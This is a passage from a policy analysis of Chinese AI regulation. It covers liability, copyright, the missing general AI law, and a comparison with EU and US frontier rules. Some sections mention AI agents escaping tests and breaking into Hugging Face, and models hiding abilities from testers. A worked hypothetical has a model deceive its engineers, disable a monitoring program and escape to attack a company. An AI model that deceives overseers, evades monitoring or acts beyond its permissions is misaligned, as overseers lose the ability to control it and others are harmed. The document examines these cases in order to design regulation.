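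The court made fault the normal basis of liability, so a person who suffers harm must show that someone acted carelessly or wrongly unless a law provides otherwise. According to Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI*, the exceptions are the Product Quality Law, which imposes strict liability, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which presumes negligence. Judges assessing fault are to consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and whether the user could foresee and control it.

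Suppose a chatbot falsely tells users that a teacher has been to prison. The teacher can notify the company, giving her real identity and some initial evidence. If the company does not act promptly, it is liable for the damage. If a user maliciously prompted the chatbot to invent the story, that user is also liable.

The court had to adapt an old rule because a website can delete a defamatory post, but a chatbot may write the same falsehood again for the next user. Chang Tsi & Partners' *China's First Judicial Rules On AI Disputes* (2026) explains that the provider must therefore stop the generation and block the relevant prompts. This is sensible, though a determined user can usually rephrase a prompt, and judges must still decide under the guidance how much blocking is enough.

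Two earlier cases show how fault works in practice. In one, a court found a provider not liable because it had clearly warned users about its model's limitations. In the other, a search platform was liable for defamation after it combined false AI-written text with the claimant's photograph. According to Chang Tsi & Partners, the outcomes differed because of how much each company was involved in producing the output.

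The rules are stricter for physical machines. If a defect in a care robot injures someone, the manufacturer and the seller face product liability, and judges will look closely at whether these companies gave honest warnings. Product liability does not cover a chatbot without a physical form. A person could therefore recover damages more easily for an arm broken by a robot than for life savings lost on a chatbot's advice, although the lost savings might be the greater harm.

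Scholars and judges both distinguish the developer, provider and user of an AI product, but this is weak evidence that the scholars influenced the judges. The court didn't need a scholars' draft to identify these roles, since any lawyer who followed an AI product from the laboratory to the customer would find them. The court relied on the Civil Code and other existing laws, and Chang Tsi & Partners point out that it created no new rights and no new form of liability.

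Academic and official proposals match slightly better on protecting companies that take precautions. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes an updated academic draft that would strengthen the safe harbour for generative AI providers, the conditions under which they escape liability for infringement. In late November 2026 the National Data Administration, the agency for data policy, proposed something similar. etnet reported that, under the agency's consultation draft, an AI company that had obeyed the law and taken reasonable measures could use this as grounds for reducing or avoiding liability. AI companies would certainly have asked for the same protection, so it is again difficult to tell whom the agency listened to.

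### Copyright in training data and in AI output

The scholars have not yet persuaded the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, on training data. Zhang and Yang would allow training on copyrighted works in most cases, and the updated proposal that MLex describes would clarify fair use for training open-source foundation models. The court said in an official Q&A that it had reached no conclusion on how to treat unauthorised training, according to Legal 500's *China's New AI Dispute Rules* (2026).

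The court was more willing to rule on personal information than on copyright. A developer can generally train on information that people have lawfully made public, within a reasonable scope, unless they have clearly refused. The developer needs their consent if the use would significantly affect their rights. The court's willingness to settle other questions about training suggests that it held back on copyright because that question was too contentious.

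The illustrator in Caixin's example therefore still has no clear answer, but the court has made her lawsuit easier to pursue. A developer that denies infringement must disclose the sources of its training data, hand over its training records and explain how the model works. If one side withholds evidence without good reason, the judge can accept the other side's account of what it contains. A company that kept poor records might lose even if it had never used her drawings.

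Local officials have been more receptive to wider fair use. Huang's *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* (2026) reports that Hangzhou's development and reform commission proposed "moderately" extending the boundaries of fair use for training data while protecting lawful rights. The draft regulation also has a separate chapter on open source and a liability exemption for open-source data. But China's Copyright Law lists the uses that need no permission and leaves further exceptions to national laws and administrative regulations. Hangzhou therefore cannot give DeepSeek a defence against an author's claim, though it can tell its own inspectors to be lenient.

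The Supreme People's Court also gave open-source developers some protection. If a developer gives away some of the code needed for AI software and openly explains its functions and security risks, judges may exempt the developer from liability when someone else uses the code to infringe rights. The clause refers to modules of code, so it is unclear whether a judge would apply it to the published weights of a complete model such as Kimi K3. The court also tells judges more generally to allow open-source developers "appropriate" exemptions, so a judge could decide either way.

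A court addressed who owns images that people make with AI before the scholars' draft did. In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in November 2023 that an image made with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was a copyrightable work. According to National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Issues First National Judicial Rules on AI Disputes*, the court reasoned that the user was the author because he had chosen the model, written the prompts, set the parameters and made the final selection. Zhang and Yang proposed protecting AI-assisted content four months later. The court may well have influenced the scholars, or both may have drawn on the same earlier debate.

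Yan Jun, a judge at the same court, told People's Daily Online that rulings of this kind "provide a foundation for future legislation and regulation". The Supreme People's Court has not yet built on this ruling. It left open whether AI-generated content deserves copyright, so another court could still rule differently.

### Can an AI be a legal person?

Some Chinese scholars have proposed a legal status for AI itself. In 2017 Yuan Zeng argued for a limited legal personality. In 2018 the civil lawyer Yang Lixin suggested an "artificial quasi-personality" for intelligent robots, though he would still have treated them as things and held manufacturers liable for harm the robots cause. Companies are a precedent for giving legal personality to something that isn't human, but a company has assets to pay damages, while an AI would have only what its owner gave it.

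The courts have not taken up the idea of legal personality for AI. In *Li v. Liu*, the Beijing Internet Court reasoned that an AI model cannot be an author because Chinese copyright law recognises only natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations as authors. For patents, the Supreme People's Court treats a person who used AI as the inventor if that person made a creative contribution to the invention's essential features. Both courts could rely on existing statutes without choosing between rival theories of personality.

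The strongest argument for a separate status is that a highly autonomous system may do something that its developer, provider and user could not have foreseen. The Supreme People's Court made autonomy a factor in judging their fault. If a judge finds that all three took reasonable care, and no stricter law applies, the person harmed may have nobody to claim from.

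## Why does China have no general AI law yet?

China has no general AI law mainly because its government has preferred to regulate one use of AI at a time and leave a broad statute for later. This explanation is inferred from officials' actions and scholars' recommendations, because the State Council gave no public reason for dropping a draft AI law from its plans in 2025. Comprehensive legislation returned to the agenda in 2026, but by early December no ministry had published a draft or set a date for one.

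### The record since 2023

The State Council publishes a legislative plan each year, and so does the NPC Standing Committee, which would have to pass the law.

| Date | Who | Commitment on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | State Council plans | Prepare a draft AI law for the NPC Standing Committee |
| 2025 | State Council plan | No draft AI law |
| 9 March 2026 | Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee | More research on AI legislation |
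| 11 May 2026 | State Council plan | Speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's "healthy development" |
| 11 May 2026 | NPC Standing Committee plan | Research and drafting, with review "as circumstances allow" |
| 27 May 2026 | Ministry of Justice | Speed up studying and advancing comprehensive legislation |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation |

In 2023 and 2024 the State Council named a specific AI bill. Since then officials have mostly promised "legislation", which could mean one law or several. NPC delegates have kept asking for an AI law, but Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* lists it among the recurring requests on which the NPC's committees had no meaningful news.

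Zhao's promise of March 2026 was weak. In the report containing it, he told the NPC that the legislature planned to write a financial law and a law against cross-border corruption that year, but he offered only research on an AI law, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026).

The NPC Standing Committee's 2026 legislative plan is the best guide to what could pass soon. It lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, but AI appears only in a third group, for preparatory projects. That group names 22 specific laws, while AI is listed only as a field in which the committee might consider a law. The committee found room for a law on activities in Antarctica, so a crowded timetable is a poor explanation. An AI law could still move sooner, because the plan lets the committee take up other laws if the Party leadership's decisions on high-tech growth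 or national security require them.

The Ministry of Justice's statement in May sounds firmer in English than in Chinese. Global Times (2026) reported that China "will accelerate legislation" on AI. In Huanqiu's Chinese report, Vice Minister Wu Zeng said 加快研究推进, "speed up studying and advancing". For rules on a unified national market, Wu used 制定 ("formulate"), which commits the government to producing a text. A July headline was also firmer than the remarks it was based on. IT之家 announced that the NDRC would speed up the "AI Law", but in the article the spokesman Jiang Yi talked about risk monitoring and emergency response and did not mention a bill.

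A Chinese bill normally needs three readings at separate sessions of the Standing Committee, which usually meets every two months. Even if the State Council submitted a draft early in 2027, it would probably not become law before the middle of that year.

### The NDRC's announcement of 3 November 2026

Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high-tech development, gave the fullest official account so far at a press conference about new sources of economic growth. Caixin reports that he described the "basic, comprehensive" legislation (基础性综合性立法), which would provide the main framework for China's AI rules, and more specific legislation on important uses of AI and on the data, computing power and algorithms that all AI systems need. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical guidelines covering the whole life cycle of an AI system.

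Much of this was already in the State Council's May plan. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) describes the same two lines of work, with data property rights and supply-chain security added to the second. In July, Wang had also promised faster AI legislation and named data misuse, deepfakes and privacy leaks as risks to prevent, according to 經濟通's *發改委：目前重點行業AI滲透率破80%* (2026).

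The November remarks were more useful on how the rules might work. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports four points:

- developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities;
- regulators will set up sandboxes for particular industries, where companies can try things out under relaxed or special rules;
- companies will get transition periods and guidance to make compliance easier;
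- officials will regularly review how the rules work and revise outdated provisions.

According to a second IT之家 report, Wang also said the government will monitor job losses and connect social security to changes in employment. It also wants to improve how deepfakes and other abuses are traced, and to help people who become emotionally dependent on AI.

The phrase "whole life cycle" could matter most for powerful models. The generative AI measures do not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research, but a life-cycle rule could apply from the start of development. However, Wang spoke of standards and guidelines, and most Chinese AI standards are voluntary. He also did not say how soon a company would have to report an incident, who would receive the report, or whether a laboratory accident would count.

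Some press coverage made the plan sound finished. Phoenix's AI research institute wrote that people regard it as one of the world's most comprehensive AI safety frameworks, a claim nobody can judge without the plan's text. SBS, a South Korean broadcaster, reported Bloomberg's more modest interpretation that Beijing was looking for a balance while recognising that AI might escape control or help hackers.

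The second line of work moved first, with the National Data Administration publishing draft opinions on data for AI on 26 November. The law firm Kangxin reports that the public had until 6 December to comment. According to IT之家's summary, a company could train AI on data it had lawfully collected in its business, or bought under a contract that did not mention AI, provided it broke no law and infringed nobody's rights. If a developer later discovered a legal problem with its data, it would have to accept liability but could still hold rights in the finished model. That would reassure a company that had spent heavily on training. However, this is a draft policy on data alone and does not address how the finished model behaves.

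### The arguments for waiting

Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, argues that AI rules should depend on context. A hospital may use a language model to summarise a patient's records, while a games company uses the same model to write dialogue. A single set of duties would probably be too light for the hospital or too heavy for the games company. This argument is weaker for training a general-purpose model, because the developer cannot know every context in advance. A model that breaks out of its test environment can also do damage before it has any users.

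In a July 2026 interview with Legal Daily, Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS made the fullest case for the official approach, which is to deal with urgent problems first through short, specific rules and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. He argues that such rules have already worked in practice, for instance against the abuse of facial recognition, and that AI's uses vary so much that a law covering all of them could end up as empty principles. He adds that court cases, local laws and pilot schemes can supply experience for a national law.

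Zhi then sets three conditions for that law. Legislators should understand how AI develops, know how industry uses it, and have a firm grasp of the existing rules and how regulators apply them. These conditions are sensible, but Zhi gives no test for when they are met, so an official who wanted to delay the law could always say that legislators did not yet understand enough. The first is especially hard to meet because AI may change faster than a committee can study it.

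Judge Yan Jun of the Beijing Internet Court also worries about acting too soon, and told People's Daily Online that trying to write perfect rules early is "unrealistic and potentially stifling". Chinese developers are behind the American leaders and short of chips, so a badly designed permit could hurt them more than it would hurt a company with a comfortable lead. The CAC's softening of its generative AI rule in 2023 suggests that officials take this risk seriously. But a cautious law need not include permits, and companies already spend time and money on several overlapping filings.

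Provinces and cities are meanwhile trying out their own laws. *Liaowang*, a state news magazine, described this in October 2026 as a way to explore more forward-looking rules on AI safety. In Jiangsu province, for example, legislators gave a first reading in July to a regulation on promoting the AI industry, planned a second for November, and expect the provincial congress to pass it in early 2027, according to the *Yangtse Evening Post*. Beijing may learn something from it about subsidies and data, but the regulation's title suggests Beijing will learn much less about controlling a dangerous model. A province could not easily test such controls anyway if the developer could move to a neighbouring province.

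### The arguments for a general law

A general law could clarify what each regulator is responsible for. Three ministries issued the guidelines on agents, five agencies issued the rules on human-like AI, and ten bodies issued the measures on ethics review. A company that makes a talking robot may have to deal with several of them. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, told Legal Daily that legislation should concentrate on the overall framework. That framework would get everyone in the industry to attend to important social values and rights, and would specify who decides each kind of question and by what procedure.

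Dai's version would be easier to write soon, because legislators don't need a settled theory of AI to decide which ministry can order a company to withdraw a model. It could still fail in practice, because Chinese laws often direct "relevant departments" to act within their existing duties, and an AI law that did the same would leave those duties overlapping.

A second reason for a law is that most AI rules have low legal rank. A 2021 State Council notice generally limits fines under departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan where a breach harms life, health or financial security. This explains the small fines in the CAC's rules. A statute could set fines large enough to matter to a company the size of Alibaba, and could let regulators stop the development of a model as well as the service built on it.

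Zhi wants to raise the legal rank of the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and safety assessment when the time is right. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an English version of the interview, obscures this point by calling the current rules "administrative regulations", which rank above the departmental rules (规章) Zhi meant. It also merges the two scholars' answers, so readers cannot tell who recommended what.

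A law might also help companies. Dai wants it to give them clear ways to comply at each stage, from data to models to applications. There is currently no public threshold for when retraining a filed model requires a full new filing. A statute probably wouldn't set that threshold, but it could require the CAC to publish one.

Pressure for legislation comes from the minister of state security as well as from professors. In an article calling for AI-specific laws, Chen Yixin wrote that existing laws, ethical principles and governance mechanisms frequently lag behind AI, according to HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He is not a neutral judge, because his ministry would probably gain powers from a new law.

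The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Zhi wants a unified law eventually, and Dai wants room for trial and error. The main choice is between a short law that divides up responsibilities, which could come fairly soon, and a detailed one that would have to wait for more experience. Wang's phrase "basic, comprehensive" could describe either law.

### Regulation triggered by visible harm

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in DigiChina's forum on the five-year plan that China uses law to promote technology. She points to two methods in the plan, "trigger-based regulation" and "sandbox regulation". The planners promised only to "explore" these methods, and they used the same verb for AGI.

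Under trigger-based regulation, the state lets companies go ahead and steps in quickly when a concrete risk emerges. According to Zhang, the state often holds back from sweeping rules until problems are "highly visible, systematic, and politically salient". She considers this tolerance central to the early growth of China's internet companies, but she acknowledges that sudden policy changes frighten investors and entrepreneurs, as the last crackdown on technology companies did.

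The history of Chinese AI rules supports much of this. Face-swap videos came before the rule on synthetic media, and reports of overworked couriers came before the worker protections in the rule on algorithms. Events abroad can also prompt rules, as when a teenager's death in Florida helped bring about China's rules on AI companions.

Zhang's view that the state has been similarly tolerant of generative AI is only partly right. The CAC published its draft measures just over four months after ChatGPT's release, without waiting for a chatbot to cause a political scandal, so the government can evidently act before harm occurs when it is worried enough about the danger.

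### Sandboxes and driverless cars

A regulatory sandbox works the other way round, because the state has to act before companies can. Zhang's example is the driverless car. Traffic laws assume a human driver, so a company could build a working driverless car and still have no legal way to use it on a public road.

Regulators therefore mark out areas where companies may operate, authorise pilot schemes, and gradually add rules on liability, insurance and technical standards. Zhang credits this approach with China's speed. She notes that robotaxis (driverless taxis) run in more than 20 Chinese cities but operate commercially in only six American ones, although Waymo and other American companies began testing years earlier. She attributes the difference to China's hierarchical government, which can quickly coordinate laws, permits and local trials once it decides that an industry is strategic.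 Democracies often move more slowly, which she accepts can better protect liberty and public safety.

Her figures count cities, not journeys or crashes, so they are evidence that approval was quick but don't measure safety. The method still seems sound for robotaxis, because each one has a known location and a limited number of passengers, and a city can suspend the permit if there are too many accidents.

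Officials would find it harder to set limits like these for a frontier model. They could let a hospital try an AI diagnosis system on a few wards, which is roughly what Wang's industry sandboxes suggest. But a model with internet access could affect systems outside the hospital, and if its weights were published, other people could run it outside the developer's control. Wang also presented sandboxes as a way to give companies more freedom, whereas a sandbox meant to contain a dangerous model would first have to restrict its developer.

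### What if the first visible harm cannot be undone?

Waiting for harm before regulating works when accidents are small, frequent and easy to see. Suppose robotaxis would have 100 accidents without a safety rule, and the rule would prevent nine in ten. Having the rule from the start would prevent 90 accidents. Writing it after the first crash would still prevent about 89, so waiting allows about one more accident. But if a disaster can happen only once, a rule written afterwards prevents nothing.

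An irreversible loss of control would be a disaster of the second kind, and it might come without a clear warning. TC260's own documents discuss a sudden leap in intelligence and models that hide their abilities from testers. TC260 also acknowledges that developers cannot recall open models. A government that accepts these possibilities has a weak case for waiting for visible harm before it acts.

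Many failures of control are reversible, however. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did damage, but people found and contained them. Wang Lihong of the CAC already treats such incidents as a warning that advanced models might escape control, according to Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack*. If regulators respond to such near misses, they could act before anything irreversible happens, as aviation authorities do when they investigate near-collisions between aircraft.

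For that to work, regulators have to hear about near misses, including those a company would rather keep quiet. The duty to disclose incidents is therefore probably the most important item in the November announcement for this risk, and it needs deadlines, a named recipient and real penalties. Regulators also need to decide in advance what they will do. In Zhang's account, the trigger is partly political, since officials step in when a problem becomes embarrassing enough. A written trigger could instead require a developer to stop training if its model disabled a shutdown command during a test. Chinese officials know how to write such thresholds, since the October export proposal sets one for computing power and another for model size.

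Yan's warning about premature rules still applies, since a test that seems sensible in 2027 might be useless two years later. A legislature can deal with this by putting the duty to test and report in the law and leaving the tests themselves to a standard that is revised every year, as TC260's safety framework already is.

The CAC and MIIT could introduce a reporting duty within months through a departmental rule, without waiting for a general AI law, but the limit on fines under such a rule would make the duty weak against a large company. A general law could also change little if its drafters took "healthy development" to mean mainly data, subsidies and consumer protection, and left out models that their developers never release.

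## How does China's approach differ from those of the European Union and the United States?

China mainly checks AI services when companies offer them to the public. The European Union (EU) requires developers of the largest models to manage serious risks, and can inspect those models itself. The United States has no general federal AI law, so the binding duties on frontier developers come mainly from a few states, which require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents. As of early December 2026, none of the three required developers to have a government licence to train a powerful model.

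### What the EU requires of the largest models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, and the European Commission supervises their developers through its AI Office. *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

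The Act places heavier duties on models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks from a model's most powerful capabilities that could seriously affect the EU market, public safety, fundamental rights or society, and that can spread through products built on the model. Because officials cannot measure all of this directly, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

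Developers can calculate in advance how much computing power training will use, and Article 52 of the Act gives them two weeks to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross the threshold. But computing power is a crude guide to danger, because with a better training method, a model that used less of it can be just as good at hacking. The threshold would also cover some Chinese models. According to ChinaTalk's figures, the largest Chinese model released by October 2026 used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the European threshold.

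Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The fuller text in RGPD's *Article 55* also requires the developer to reduce risks from the model's development, sale and use. The developer must report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Unlike TC260's standard for Chinese chatbots, the Act doesn't set a number of test questions or a pass mark. Testers can therefore adapt to new dangers, but a company and the AI Office may disagree about whether the company tested enough.

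### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Stan's (2026) *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that it can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. It can also recall a model in extreme cases, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in Cornelißen's (2026) *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A regulation in force since 10 August sets out how developers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a developer does not have to wait for its approval.

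The EU's AI Office has started with requests for information, the first of which it sent on 24 August, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain their training data and copyright compliance, and that developers of some of the most advanced models received questions about security, outside testing and monitoring.

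On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about agents that had escaped from tests. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies must report them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had called the matter an investigation. Virkkunen described information requests as the first step, which an investigation might follow, so Euronews probably used the word loosely.

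The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the whole office has about 125. The EU also has trouble getting access to models. It needed months to test Anthropic's Mythos after American export control orders, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. A European right to inspect a model is much less useful if the US government can delay access to it.

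### What the American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. According to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of frontier AI rules, the act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold, and its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The largest Chinese model of October 2026 would have been well below the Californian threshold.

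Illinois passed its law in July 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right way to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The weakness is that companies write their own frameworks and can make promises vague enough to keep easily. Illinois will require annual independent audits, which may expose some of these vague promises, but not until 2028.

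The US federal government has mostly chosen voluntary measures. In September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed a White House accord on "Super Intelligence", his administration's name for AI. Under the accord, companies are to set up internal teams to monitor capabilities, hire outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the reports, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. Like TC260's safety framework, the accord carries no legal penalty for companies that ignore it, but the Chinese framework was written by regulators and is much more detailed.

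The Trump administration has also tried to override state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists an executive order of December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, a legislative framework of March 2026, and a policy statement that the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July. None of these is a statute, and the three frontier laws still stood in early December.

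Congress could change that with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, auditing and incident reports. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stronger state laws should survive. A Utah legislator objects to the bill's three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The states have partly prepared for a federal law, as all three let developers meet certain duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

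### The three systems compared

The table covers rules for powerful general models in early December 2026.

| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules cover | Public AI services, their training data and output | General-purpose models, plus particular uses of AI | Frontier developers, under state laws |
| What triggers a duty | Offering a service to the Chinese public | For the heavier duties, 10^25 operations or designation | In California, 10^26 operations; main duties also depend on revenue |
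| Check before release | Filing, with tests of data and answers | The developer's own evaluation | The developer's own assessment |
| Who evaluates | The developer; the CAC reviews the filing | The developer and outside experts; the AI Office can also test | The developer; auditors in Illinois from 2028 |
| Disclosure | Filing number and AI labels to users; details to the CAC | Training summary to the public; incidents to the AI Office | Safety framework to the public; incidents to the state |
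| Loss of control | Voluntary framework and guidelines on agents | One of the risks to manage; disputed during tests | Part of California's risk assessment; voluntary accord |
| Ethics review | Required for sensitive projects | No ethics committee required for models | No ethics committee required |
| Main penalty | Suspension of the service | 3% of turnover or €15 million; recall | In California, up to $1 million per violation |

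Of the three, only China has a general ethics review that a commercial AI project may have to pass before work starts. Western universities have ethics boards, but these mostly deal with research on people, and a company that trains a model on text would rarely need a review. Chinese committees don't have to publish their findings, so outsiders have no equivalent for a company in Hangzhou of the published safety framework against which they can compare a Californian company's conduct.

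### One model released in all three places

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and plans to offer it as a chatbot in Shanghai, Paris and San Francisco. For several months before the launch, its engineers use the model to write code. During this time, the model deceives them and disables a monitoring program to finish a task. The engineers then discover that the model can also break into well-protected computer networks.

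China's generative AI measures don't apply before launch. An ethics committee that had reviewed the project could suspend it, but China's AI rules contain no clear duty to tell a regulator what happened.

In the EU, the company should already have notified the Commission about the model's size. It is harder to determine whether the other duties apply. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But a company can also place a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk.

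The company would say its engineers were doing research. The Commission could reply that a tool they rely on every day is already in service. Both arguments are reasonable, and a court might have to decide between them.

California's statute is clearer on this point. A large developer's framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that evades human oversight. The developer must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of its assessments, every three months by default, so the state could learn of a problem late. If a model deceives the developer to defeat its monitoring, that is also a reportable incident, provided it happens outside a test for such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. California would probably hear about the problem, but the statute doesn't let officials order the company to stop.

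The Act might apply if the model escaped and attacked a hosting company in France. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply once a model got out and affected the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt the Act reaches that far. Four members of the European Parliament also think the Act leaves out the testing phase, and see this as a gap to fix.

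Article 55's mention of "development" helps the Commission's case, since a developer can hardly reduce those risks if its duties begin only at launch. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* adds that the exclusion doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. The company could answer that it never meant to test its model on a French business. The Commission's reading also has a practical drawback, because the safety duties would become enforceable only after the containment had failed.

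California's statute also has a gap here, because it counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that only stole data might not qualify unless it met another part of the definition. Chinese regulators could use the Cybersecurity Law if the attack damaged networks in China, but that would do little to help the French company.

Once the company is ready to launch, the CAC's filing process tests something quite different from the other two systems.

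| Risk | China | European Union | California's frontier law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot criticises the Communist Party | Tested before launch | Not a systemic risk | Not covered |
| It makes sexual images of a real person without consent | Content rules apply | Banned since 2 December 2026 | Not covered; other laws may apply |
| It helps a user attack a power company | Refusal tests may help, but they don't measure hacking ability | Developer must test for it and reduce the risk | Developer must assess it if the harm could be catastrophic |
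| It defeats monitoring during internal use | Ethics committee may act | Disputed | Developer must assess it and may have to report it |
| It escapes and attacks a French company | Cybersecurity Law, if networks in China suffer damage | Commission claims it can act | May not be reportable without injuries |

In the European Union or California, the company could launch the model without being asked how it responds to questions about Tiananmen, but would have to describe the model's hacking ability. The company might still understate that ability. The EU's AI Office could then test the model itself, if it had enough staff and learned of the problem in time.

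### Does China regulate content while the West regulates safety?

China's filing deals mainly with data and content, whereas the EU and California impose binding duties on dangerous capabilities. China is the only one of the three that checks answers to political questions before launch.

But the EU regulates content too. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The 7% cap is more than twice the percentage cap for mishandling a model with systemic risk. The EU also requires machine-readable marks on synthetic content, much like China's hidden labels. This requirement took effect in August 2026, and older systems had until 2 December to comply, according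 to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Chinese officials also pay attention to safety. TC260 described the dangers of loss of control and recursive self-improvement a month before the European Commission's AI scientific panel met to discuss them on 9 October. However, European developers can be fined for failing to manage such dangers, while China's framework is voluntary. China's planned mandatory standard for agents would reduce this difference, at least for companies that sell agents.

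### Is China strict and the United States lax?

How China's approach compares depends on how one measures strictness, and comparative studies have not measured it well. In the doctoral dissertation *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI*, Du (2025) counted how often official documents from 2017 to 2024 mentioned particular themes. Binding legislation made up 37.9% of the mentions of regulatory approaches in the Chinese documents, and its presence grew by 50% over the period. Du concludes that China has a state-centred model with binding laws, while the United States prefers voluntary frameworks and innovation.

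The counts show what officials write about, but each mention of a law counts the same whether the law carries small or large fines. The sample includes China's 2017 plan, even though the plan imposes no duties on developers. The American documents include a White House order on AI that Trump later revoked, and the sample ends before California's law and the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

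Kurtz and Krawiecka mapped what a company must do under all three systems when it gives AI agents their own accounts and access rights, and found "irreconcilable conflicts". The mapping is useful to a company that operates under all three, but it doesn't measure strictness either, because two mild rules can contradict each other.

For the company in the example, the three jurisdictions would rank differently in strictness under each of several simple measures. The EU could fine it up to $60 million, or 3% of its revenue, for breaching the systemic-risk duties. California's limit is $1 million per violation. In China, the maximum fine for failing to file an algorithm is about $14,000, and the Cybersecurity Law's heaviest fine for network failures is about $1.4 million. By fines alone, China would be the most lenient for many breaches.

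China is clearly the strictest before launch, since only its filing process makes a company wait. It also has the most visible enforcement after its 2026 campaign, although that campaign dealt mainly with paperwork, content and fraud. The European Commission had found no breach of the AI Act in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx.

The federal government's approach to safety duties can fairly be called lax, but the label fits the United States as a whole less well. State legislators have proposed thousands of AI bills in recent years, according to the law firm Goodwin's podcast *Why State AI Laws Are Piling Up* (2026). The federal government can also be strict when it sees a security interest, as the export control orders on Mythos showed. On internal use, where the most capable models spend their first months, California requires more of developers than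 China's AI rules clearly do.

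## What does China want from international AI governance?

China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for AI rules. It wants those rules to give developing countries more access to the technology and leave each government free to regulate AI at home. It has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in Shanghai. In its main proposals up to early December 2026, China calls for AI to stay under human control, but none of these proposals would limit work on AGI or let foreign inspectors check on it.

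### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, through which China finances infrastructure abroad. In it, the government called for testing based on risk level, and for AI that people can review, monitor, trace and always control. It supported UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. It also objected to exclusive groups of countries and to unilateral measures that disrupt AI supply chains, which was clearly aimed at the American chip controls of a year earlier.

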